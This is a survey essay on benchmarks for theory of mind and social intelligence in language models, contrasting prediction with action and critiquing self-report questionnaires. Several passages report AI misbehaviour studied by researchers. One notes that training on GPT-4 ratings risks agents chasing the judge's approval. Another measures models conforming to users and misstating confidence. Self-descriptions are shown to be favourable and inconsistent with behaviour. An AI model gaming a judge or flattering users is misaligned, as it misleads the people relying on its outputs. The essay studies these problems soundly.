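If theory-of-mind scores correlated almost perfectly with general reasoning scores, that would not show that the models lack theory of mind. Wechsler held that social intelligence in people is only general intelligence applied to social situations, and the same could be true of models. A model that works out where Sally will look for her marble has still inferred what she believes, even if it uses the same ability to solve logic puzzles.

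However, a near-perfect correlation would limit what a developer could claim. If a new model scores higher on both mathematics and theory of mind, the developer may present these gains as two separate achievements. Without evidence that the benchmarks measure different abilities, both gains may reflect the same improvement.

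## Predicting other people versus acting well with them

A benchmark could measure something distinct from general reasoning and still be a poor guide to how a model will treat people. Edward Thorndike's definition of social intelligence covered both understanding people and managing them, but the written tests that followed mainly measured understanding. Psychologists came closer to measuring conduct when they watched people in interviews and role plays. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks are more like the written tests. For example, a model reads about Sally and predicts where she will look for her marble, but doesn't have to help her find it.

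This omission may matter less in people, because they tend to act on what they predict. Someone who expects a friend to be half an hour late will usually bring a book. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that testers take this link for granted in people but cannot do so with language models. Wong and colleagues' results showed that the link is imperfect even in people.

### Prediction error and regret

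Riemer and colleagues use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict what another agent will do or infer the beliefs or feelings behind its behaviour. The question about Sally's marble tests this ability. They use "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt one's own actions to how another agent behaves.

In a game with repeated rounds, each ability has its own measure:

prediction error = wrong predictions / all predictions

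regret per round = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the reward the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward it would have earned with the best possible play against this partner. A model that always played the best response would have a regret of 0. Prediction error depends only on the model's predictions and regret depends only on its actions, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

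### An opponent who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is always paper.

| Model's move | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 2 |

Someone who chose at random would play each move a third of the time and average 1 point of regret per round. The language models in this first experiment were old. Llama 2, for example, dates from 2023.

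| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played about as badly as someone choosing at random. The last column shows how little its prediction errors alone would have lowered its score. A wrong prediction leads to a draw or a loss instead of a win, which lowers the score by 1.5 points on average. Since 3.2 per cent of its predictions were wrong, the average reduction would have been about 0.05 points.

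The simple program chose its moves based on which ones had worked before, and used a separate frequency counter to make its predictions. Its regret was much lower than any language model's, although several of the models predicted nearly as well.

Llama 2's even mixture of moves can be defended as the safest strategy in game theory, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that playing safe makes little sense against an opponent who has played rock 50 times in a row. In a later experiment, they removed any need for caution by telling the newer Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, and it still had a regret of 0.24.

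That result also makes the failure harder to interpret. Llama 3 did not have to infer anything about its opponent, so its remaining errors came from something else, such as difficulty using a long record of earlier rounds. Removing some information from the prompt improved its play in some games.

Riemer and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It played well against an opponent with one fixed move, with a regret of only 0.07, slightly lower than the simple program's. But it correctly predicted just 63.7 per cent of the opponent's moves, and acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.54.

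The model did worse when its opponent played tit-for-tat, responding to the model's previous move, and its regret rose to 0.91. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, the model predicted 88.9 per cent of a tit-for-tat partner's moves but had a regret of 4.79, compared with the program's 0.25. But in a game about agreeing on one of two options, the model adapted to a tit-for-tat partner better than the program did.

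### What Mary knows about the crisps

A model can also fail before it has to act, if it knows what someone believes but cannot work out what follows. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked three questions:

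- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

A later version of the paper includes GPT-5.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
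| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on each question, so GPT-4o's 15.3 per cent means it consistently made the same kind of mistake. It seems to have judged Mary using information she didn't have, much as a young child points to the box where the marble really is.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step helped only somewhat. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's reasoning was that a neighbour who knew or suspected this would stay away and call animal control. It left out the fact that the neighbour had no reason to suspect a snake.

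Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knew worked better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on judging actions rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent, which suggests that it had the necessary information but had not used it. GPT-4o's rose only to 42.2 per cent. The reminder also hinted that the character's knowledge mattered, and real conversations seldom provide such a hint.

The question of whether an action was reasonable is slightly ambiguous, because buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea even if Mary could not have known they were mouldy. But the question of what she will do does not have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 still answered more than a third of those questions incorrectly.

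Under Riemer and colleagues' definitions, even predicting that Mary will pay is literal theory of mind, since the model does not have to interact with her. *DialToM* (2026) also distinguishes literal from functional theory of mind, but it counts forecasting how a conversation will go as functional. A good "functional" score may therefore reflect how well a model predicts rather than how well it behaves.

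### Conversations with a goal

Some benchmarks do score what a model does. In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023), two agents play characters with private goals. For example, one might want to sell a chair for a high price and the other to buy it cheaply. Zhou and Zhu found significant differences between models, and a subset of scenarios that was difficult for all of them. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) describes SOTOPIA as the field's most authoritative benchmark and cites three earlier studies that relied on it alone.

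SOTOPIA's overall score is the average of seven ratings, which cover believability, relationships, knowledge, secrets, social rules, material benefits and whether the character achieved its goal. Goal achievement is rated from 0 to 10, and social rules from −10 for the worst violations to 0 for none. An agent that fully achieves its goal by breaking social rules as badly as the scale allows therefore gets the same total on these two ratings as one that breaks no rules and achieves nothing, so a developer cannot tell them apart from the average.

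SocialEval scores understanding and conduct separately. The understanding score measures whether a model recognizes social abilities such as persuasion, and the conduct score measures whether the lines it chooses in the branching scripts achieve the main character's goal. Chen and colleagues tested 19 models. The table compares the English-version scores of DeepSeek-R1, which reached the goal most often overall, with those of the average person.

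| Task | DeepSeek-R1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing social abilities | 75.4% | 79.1% |
| Reaching the goal, all scripts | 45.7% | 55.2% |
| Scripts about cooperating, negotiating or helping | 52.8% | 59.9% |
| Scripts about competing | 30.8% | 40.0% |
| Scripts that involve harming others' interests | 26.4% | 50.0% |

The model was closer to people at recognizing abilities than at reaching goals, as one would expect if understanding people does not guarantee acting well with them. The exact gaps are uncertain because the human scores came from 20 graduate students who each completed only 14 scripts.

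By far the largest gap was in the scripts that involve harming others. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to choose positive behaviour even when it kept them from reaching the goal, while people adjusted to the situation. This may reflect the models' training more than their ability, since developers try to make chatbots considerate. Thorndike wrote of acting "wisely", and a model that loses because it does not manipulate someone may still have done so.

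Choosing from a list is also easier than finding something to say. When Chen and colleagues asked five models to write the next line, 60 per cent of the English lines resembled one of the listed options. For those lines, the models chose the similar option 80 per cent of the time. So a model's choice resembled what it wrote in only about half of cases.

### Sharing a house and matching words

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others do not, and may enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs on, while only its partner can reach that cabinet. After each attempt, the researchers ask the agents what their partners knew.

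Juneja and colleagues report that none of the seven models completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, yet on the same tasks they answered an average of 45 per cent of the belief questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure requires three successes and the second only one. The averages below, calculated from the models' individual results, use the same standard for both.

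| Tasks and standard | Completed the task | Answered the belief question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks, single attempt | 19% | 19% |
| Standard tasks, all three attempts | 6% | 6% |
| Hard tasks, single attempt | 5% | 45% |
| Hard tasks, all three attempts | 0% | 16% |

On the standard tasks, there was no average gap between belief-question accuracy and task completion. The two Gemini models completed 39 and 43 per cent of the tasks, while each answered 28 per cent of the belief questions correctly.

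How the researchers produced the hard tasks may explain part of the difference. An AI agent wrote all the tasks after seeing examples. For the hard set, 90 per cent of the examples were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. This favoured tasks that are hard to complete, but not necessarily ones with hard belief questions. The failures are still informative because the researchers had checked that the tasks were solvable, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which tasks they chose.

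*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler game, which leaves less room for planning errors. The game relies on Schelling points, answers that people can agree on without communicating because they stand out. Two copies of a model receive different professions and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

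| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It does not depend on either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models did so only 20 to 30 per cent of the time when just one player knew the other's profession. They usually failed because the better-informed player ignored what the other did not know. When neither player knew, almost all the models failed with general prompts, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. Telling the models to consider what the other player knew helped, but most still made the expected choice only 10 to 30 per cent of the time.

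In many failed games, the models correctly described in their written reasoning what both players knew, but still chose different words. This is close to what Riemer and colleagues found with older models. However, most of the models that struggled were small open ones, so the study is better evidence of a persistent gap in small models than in the strongest ones.

The expected answers are also open to question. Two players who know each other's professions win the game if they both choose "scalpel", but Rocca and colleagues do not count this as the right kind of success. They also did not test people, so nobody knows how many pairs would choose "bicycle". A player who knows nothing about the other might reasonably choose "stitches", because it is related to two of the other words.

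Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the scenarios, so it was choosing among words that matched its own associations.

### Poor planning, AI judges and good play without a theory

A model can fail an interactive test for reasons that have little to do with understanding people. *ToMAS* (2026), a small benchmark built from the failures of teams of AI agents, separates failures in which an agent misjudged what a partner knew from those caused by faults in the agent's tools or in the rules for exchanging messages. It also cites evidence that capable models sometimes coordinate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping. Such a model may understand its partner well but still not help.

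Juneja and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations by first running every task with all private information revealed to every agent and rejecting the tasks that the agents still failed. Without this check, 51 per cent of the tasks would have been physically impossible. They then examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems in handling what agents knew. In one of these, an agent revealed the location of the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one.

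But knowing when to send a message depends partly on planning. A stricter control would require the same planning without involving another mind. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, researchers could replace the opponent with a machine that pays out for one of three buttons. If a model did equally badly with the machine, its difficulty would not be specifically social.

Scores that depend on another model's ratings raise a different problem. SOTOPIA uses ratings from both GPT-4 and people. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings to train agents, which risks teaching them to prioritize high ratings from GPT-4 over satisfying the people they will deal with. *SOTOPIA-π* also collected human ratings as a check. The tasks in the simulated house avoid this problem because a program can check whether the object is on the right cabinet.

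Good behaviour may also require no theory of mind in the ordinary sense. The simple program that beat Llama 2 had only a table of past rewards and did not attribute beliefs to its opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept this. They define functional theory of mind by results and argue that, for practical purposes, it does not matter whether a model represents anyone's mind. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) similarly requires only that an agent's behaviour be "consistent with" holding and updating models of other agents.

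This is a reasonable way to define a useful skill, but it departs from Premack and Woodruff's definition, which requires attributing mental states. The difference could matter in a new situation. Someone who learns that an opponent plays rock because she thinks it is lucky can guess that she will also play it in an important final, while a table of past rewards gives no reason to expect this.

Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that predictions are also useful on their own. A manager may ask a chatbot only to predict how an employee is likely to take bad news, then decide what to say without its help. A test of literal theory of mind is the more relevant test for that use, but it is inadequate when the chatbot delivers the news itself.

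### Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

The makers of the George Washington test at least compared its scores with supervisors' ratings. Researchers have seldom made a similar comparison for language models. The most direct attempt, *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines whether raising a model's theory-of-mind scores also makes it more useful.

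The researchers used four published methods of improving scores on existing theory-of-mind benchmarks, two that change the prompt and two that train the model further. They applied all four to Llama 3.1 8B and three to GPT-4o, and both models' scores improved. They then tested the improved models on practical tasks with simulated users, such as solving problems, editing documents and offering emotional support.

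None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on the practical problems. On one set of questions, GPT-4o's score rose at best from 83.2 to 83.4 per cent, while one version of Llama fell from 71.4 to 69.6 per cent. GPT-4o improved significantly at emotional support, but the gains were small, and further training significantly lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct.

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people for conversations about problems such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, participants ranked replies from different versions of the same model without knowing which version wrote each reply. The researchers concluded that the improvements were often too subtle for users to notice.

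This result is evidence against assuming that a model with a higher benchmark score will help users more. It is weaker evidence that the benchmarks measure nothing useful, because the study compared versions of a single model, whose abilities may have differed only slightly. A comparison of very different models might find a clearer relation. Three rounds of conversation also cannot show whether anyone's situation improved afterwards.

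Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did compare many models, but the outcome they measured was performance on other text tasks. They gave 23 open models four benchmarks of common sense, including SocialIQa, and eight tasks that require unstated knowledge, such as recognizing sarcasm or an indirect request. They checked whether the benchmark scores improved predictions of task performance for a family of models left out of the analysis, after allowing for model size and general ability.

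The scores were most consistently helpful in predicting performance on two of the eight tasks, a set of false-belief questions and a test of whether described events are physically possible. They helped little in predicting how well a model recognizes sarcasm. Gevers and Daelemans also found little evidence that a social benchmark predicts social tasks better than other benchmarks do. Some tasks had fewer than 100 questions, so the researchers may have missed weaker relations.

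No published study appears to have given a theory-of-mind benchmark to many models and then compared the scores with how well each model served real people. A company that handles customer complaints could run such a study by assigning customers at random to different models and recording how many complaints each model resolved. It would also need the models' scores on a general benchmark, to check whether adding the theory-of-mind scores improves the prediction. With ten models, a correlation below about .63 could easily be due to chance, so several companies might have to pool their results.

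## Self-report scales, self-efficacy and models that rate themselves

Having people or models rate their own social skill is much quicker than watching how they treat others. But these ratings depend partly on self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own ability. The George Washington test avoided this problem because it had an answer key, which later questionnaires lacked. Researchers now give questionnaires of this later kind to language models.

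### Why psychologists turned to questionnaires

By the 1980s, psychologists had reasons to look for an alternative to tests with right and wrong answers. Scores on written tests correlated with verbal intelligence, different picture tests often gave inconsistent results, and interviews required trained judges. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no answer key. It can also cover someone's whole social life instead of a dozen invented situations.

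A test measures maximal performance, the best someone can do when they try. Weis and Süß argue that self-reports are better suited to measuring typical performance, or what someone usually does. For example, a doctor may recognize fear in a photograph but rarely look up from the computer during appointments. The doctor would do well on a test that used such photographs, but honest answers to a questionnaire might reveal the habit.

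In a 1986 study, Herbert Marlowe set out to show that social intelligence has several parts and is independent of academic intelligence. He took four parts from earlier research: social interest, social self-efficacy, empathy skills and social performance skills. He therefore included self-efficacy in the construct deliberately. The factor analysis produced five factors instead of these four, and the social measures were almost uncorrelated with tests of academic ability.

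This result doesn't clearly provide the discriminant evidence that the George Washington test lacked, because Marlowe measured social intelligence entirely by self-report and academic intelligence by tests. A questionnaire about tidiness would probably also be unrelated to a vocabulary test, but that wouldn't make tidiness a form of intelligence. Marlowe also lacked convergent evidence that people who described themselves as socially skilled really were.

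Brown and Anthony's 1990 study is more informative. Self-ratings and peer ratings formed separate factors, though they should have agreed if both reflected social skill. Peers can be wrong too, since a friend may see someone only at parties. But the result is what you would expect if self-ratings depend heavily on people's general view of themselves.

Riggio's Social Skills Inventory, also from 1986, shows how hard it can be to interpret a self-rating. People who scored high on its social sensitivity scale tended to describe themselves on a personality questionnaire as shy, apprehensive and tense. Someone who worries about what others think may well feel sensitive to other people without reading them accurately. Riggio considered the links with personality evidence for the inventory, and high scorers also reported richer social contacts, but all of this evidence came from the same people's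 descriptions of themselves.

### The Tromsø Social Intelligence Scale

Many of these measures were long or complicated. Silvera and two colleagues at the University of Tromsø in Norway introduced a shorter one in *The Tromso Social Intelligence Scale, a self-report measure of social intelligence* (2001). People rate how well each of 21 statements describes them, from 1 (extremely poorly) to 7 (extremely well). For unfavourable statements, the scorer subtracts the answer from 8, so a high score always means a favourable self-description. PsyToolkit, a website that hosts psychological questionnaires, lists the statements and the average scores from the original research.

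| Subscale (range 7 to 49) | Sample statement | Favourable statements | Average, women | Average, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social information processing | "I can predict other peoples' behavior" | 7 of 7 | 33.1 | 32.3 |
| Social skills | "I fit in easily in social situations" | 3 of 7 | 33.2 | 32.8 |
| Social awareness | "I find people unpredictable" | 0 of 7 | 37.5 | 36.4 |

Grieve and Mahar (2013), in *Can social intelligence be measured?*, tested the English version on 328 people and found the same three factors as in Norway. Scores were very stable over two weeks. In a sample of 116, they were strongly related to political skill, emotional intelligence and empathy, and only weakly related to a tendency to give socially desirable answers. Among men, scores were unrelated to that tendency. Grieve and Mahar concluded that the scale captures social intelligence.

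There are two reasons to doubt this. Psychologists usually measure political skill, emotional intelligence and empathy with questionnaires too, so people with a high opinion of themselves could score high on all of them. The wording of the statements may also have helped to create the factors. Predicting people's behaviour and finding them unpredictable are near opposites, yet they belong to different subscales, one containing only favourable statements and the other only unfavourable ones. Some people may readily agree with praise of themselves but hesitate to deny a fault. That would separate the two subscales even if they measured the same ability, both in the original and in every translation that kept the wording.

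The scale is still used. Demlie and Andualem (2024), in *Validation of the Tromso Social Intelligence Scale (TSIS) in the Ethiopian Context*, tested an Amharic version on 343 university students.

### Social intelligence or social self-efficacy

Grieve and Mahar described what the scale measures as "trait or typical" social intelligence, a more modest claim than the scale's name implies. Petrides, Mason and Sevdalis (2011), in *Preliminary validation of the construct of trait social intelligence*, had already defined trait social intelligence as people's perceptions of their own social abilities. They also called it "trait social self-efficacy" and classed it as part of personality.

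Grieve, Witteveen and colleagues then used ideas from trait social intelligence to build an 18-item questionnaire that explicitly measured confidence (*Development and validation of a measure of cognitive and behavioural social self-efficacy*, 2014). Answers from 301 people formed two factors, confidence in understanding others and confidence in one's social skills. These resemble the two halves of Edward Thorndike's definition, understanding people and managing them, but they are beliefs about those abilities.

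Such a belief can be far from the actual ability. In an invented example, Ana and Ben rate themselves on three of the Tromsø statements. They then watch 40 clips of real conversations and judge whether the listener in each was annoyed. Their answers are checked against what the listeners reported afterwards. Guessing would give about 20 correct answers.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand other peoples' feelings" | 7 | 3 |
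| "I am good at getting on good terms with new people" | 6 | 3 |
| "I have often hurt others without realizing it" | 1 (scored as 7) | 5 (scored as 3) |
| Self-report total, out of 21 | 20 | 9 |
| Clips judged correctly, out of 40 | 21 | 34 |

Ana talks easily to strangers and seldom notices when they lose interest, so she has little reason to doubt herself. Ben does notice, and he remembers his mistakes. The third statement is especially unfair to him. People who hurt someone and never found out cannot report it, so the statement lowers the scores of those who later realized what they had done.

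The questionnaire measures Ana's and Ben's confidence correctly. A therapist treating Ben for social anxiety, for example, would want to know that he underrates himself. But an employer who took the scores as a measure of social intelligence would hire Ana to handle complaints because she scored higher.

Real people usually differ less than Ana and Ben, and confidence may be somewhat related to skill. Petrides and colleagues chose 30 of 130 students, 15 with high scores and 15 with low scores on a 145-item self-report questionnaire. These students saw 24 photographs of faces for two seconds each and identified the emotions. The high scorers made 4.3 errors on average and the low scorers 5.9. This is better evidence than another questionnaire would be, because the photographs had an answer key.

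The study was small, however, and it exaggerated the relation by leaving out students with middling scores. If the questionnaire scores were normally distributed, a gap of this size between the extremes implies a correlation of only about .25 among all students, or 6 per cent shared variance. Riggio and colleagues had found correlations near zero between self-reported skills and the Guilford group's tests.

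Petrides and colleagues also had the students read about Ralph, who fails to return an important favour to a friend. High scorers considered apologies more appropriate than low scorers did. But knowing that Ralph should apologize is easier than apologizing, and the researchers suggested that later studies check whether high scorers actually apologize more often.

### When models fill in the questionnaire

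Most theory-of-mind benchmarks do not have the self-efficacy problem, because they score a model's answers against a key. If a model answers with complete confidence that Sally will look in the box, the answer is still marked wrong. The problem can still arise when researchers give a model a questionnaire about its personality, empathy or social skills and treat the answers as facts about the model.

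Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, warn against confusing studies of a model's own traits with studies in which the model plays a person. If a model answers a questionnaire as a shy retired teacher, its answers show how well it imitates such a person, not whether the model itself is shy in any sense.

Even when a model answers as itself, it tends to describe itself favourably. Earlier studies often found unusually high agreeableness and low neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or upset). Li, Chen and colleagues also mention research in which models handled unfavourably worded questions inconsistently. This could badly distort results on the Tromsø scale. A model that answered 7 to every statement would score 49 for social information processing, 25 for social skills and 7 for social awareness. A researcher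 might mistake this blanket agreement for a striking profile.

### Self-description and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. For the self-descriptions, they used a standard questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals.

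They first compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less from run to run, and the relationships between their traits were more like those in people. For example, models that reported more conscientiousness also reported more self-regulation. By the usual standards for questionnaires, the further training seemed to have given the models more coherent personalities.

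The researchers then gave 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

| Task | Behaviour of interest |
|---|---|
| Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some win points and others lose them | Risk-taking |
| Match names from two social groups with positive or negative words | Stereotyping |
| Answer factual questions and rate confidence, then rate it again on review | Honesty about what one knows |
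| Answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user gives a conflicting opinion | Conforming to the user |

About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, compared with the 5 per cent or so that chance would typically produce. But only 52 per cent of the significant links went in the direction that studies of people would predict, so using those studies to predict the direction would have been little better than tossing a coin.

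The largest models did somewhat better. The direction matched the human pattern in 64 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. Han and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, and current models are much more capable than the ones they tested, so the mismatch may have shrunk.

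The comparison with people is also imperfect because studies of people usually compare different individuals, while the results for each model compare repeated runs of that model with different prompts and settings. The results show whether GPT-4o conforms more in runs where it rates itself as more agreeable, but not whether a model that generally rates itself as agreeable conforms more than other models do.

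An experiment in the same study avoids some of these difficulties. The researchers instructed the models to take on an agreeable personality in some runs, then checked whether self-ratings or behaviour could identify those runs. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had the instruction by about 37 to 81, depending on the instruction's wording. The same rise in conformity, the behavioural measure, multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. The instruction greatly changed how the models described themselves but had little consistent effect on whether they gave in to the user.

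Conformity is a narrow measure of agreeableness, since a kind person can keep their opinion on a moral dilemma and express it gently. The instruction may have changed the models' tone, which the task did not score. But the questionnaire would have been almost useless to a developer trying to predict whether a chatbot would give in to users.

### A questionnaire about online shopping

*AI Psychometrics* reaches a more favourable conclusion about questionnaires. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations and compared their answers with those of 248 people. The survey covers how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon.

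Answers to questions about the same topic generally correlated, but LLaMA-2 did not meet the standard for convergent validity. In all four models, the three topics were distinct enough to count as evidence of discriminant validity. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use explained 44 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's stated intention to buy, compared with 60 per cent in people and 18 per cent in GPT-3.5.

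These results are hard to interpret because of how the researchers got different answers from the same model. A model tends to give the same answers every time, so for each of 500 runs, they chose a random question and assigned it a random answer. The model then answered the remaining questions one at a time, with all the earlier answers in its context. Suppose the random answer is that recommendations make shopping much more enjoyable. A model that continues the survey sensibly will probably also answer that they make shopping more interesting. The answers agree because the model keeps them consistent, even if it has no lasting attitude to recommendations.

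Among people, ease of use predicted the intention to buy much more strongly than usefulness did (coefficients of .65 and .22), but usefulness was the stronger predictor for all four language models. Li and colleagues still counted this as agreement with people because all the relations were positive.

The study is good evidence that some models understand how answers to a questionnaire usually fit together, which may explain why the stronger models produced more orderly results. It is consistent with Han and colleagues' findings, which also showed that self-descriptions were coherent. But coherent answers and a stated intention to shop at Amazon don't show how a model will treat people.

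### Training a model to talk about itself

A model's self-description can also change without a corresponding change in its theory of mind. In March 2026, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* reported an experiment on three small open models, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Meta's Llama family. Developers often train models not to claim that they are conscious or have emotions, partly because such claims could encourage delusions in vulnerable users. The researchers wanted to know whether this training also weakens theory of mind, since how people think about their own minds is closely related to how they think about other minds.

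They altered the models' internal activity to reduce the effect of safety training. The models then attributed more agency, consciousness, sentience and personhood to themselves, and were more likely to say they had a soul. They also attributed more of a mind to other things, such as robots and animals. Before the change, the models had rated the minds of chatbots lower than a sample of 500 people did, but afterwards they rated them higher.

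The models' scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks did not change significantly. They rose by 2.4 percentage points on one and 0.8 on SimpleToM, and fell by 4.2 on Hi-ToM. That fall was close to significant, so the experiment does not rule out a small loss. But it showed no sign that models that described themselves as having more of a mind had become better at reasoning about other minds.

The questions in this study were about having a mind, not social skill, so the result applies to social-skill questionnaires only by analogy. But some statements in those questionnaires involve both. A model trained to deny having feelings might be less likely to agree that it understands other people's feelings, even if it predicts them well. A developer who wanted a warmer chatbot could train the same model to agree. The two versions would get different empathy scores, even though they might predict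 feelings equally well.

"Self-efficacy" is at most an analogy when applied to models. A person's low social confidence can come partly from conversations that went badly, and it may keep them from starting new ones. A chatbot's self-rating may come from human writing, from its developer's decisions about how it should describe itself, or from the wording of the question. Without evidence that the rating reflects the model's past successes or affects what it attempts, there is little reason to call it confidence.

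A better counterpart to self-efficacy would be a model's predictions of its own performance on particular tasks. Han and colleagues came close to this when they compared the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on factual questions. A researcher could do the same with false-belief stories by asking the model before each story how likely it is to answer correctly. If its estimates averaged 90 per cent and it answered 60 per cent correctly, it would be overconfident, as Ana is, but its theory-of-mind score would still be 60 per cent.
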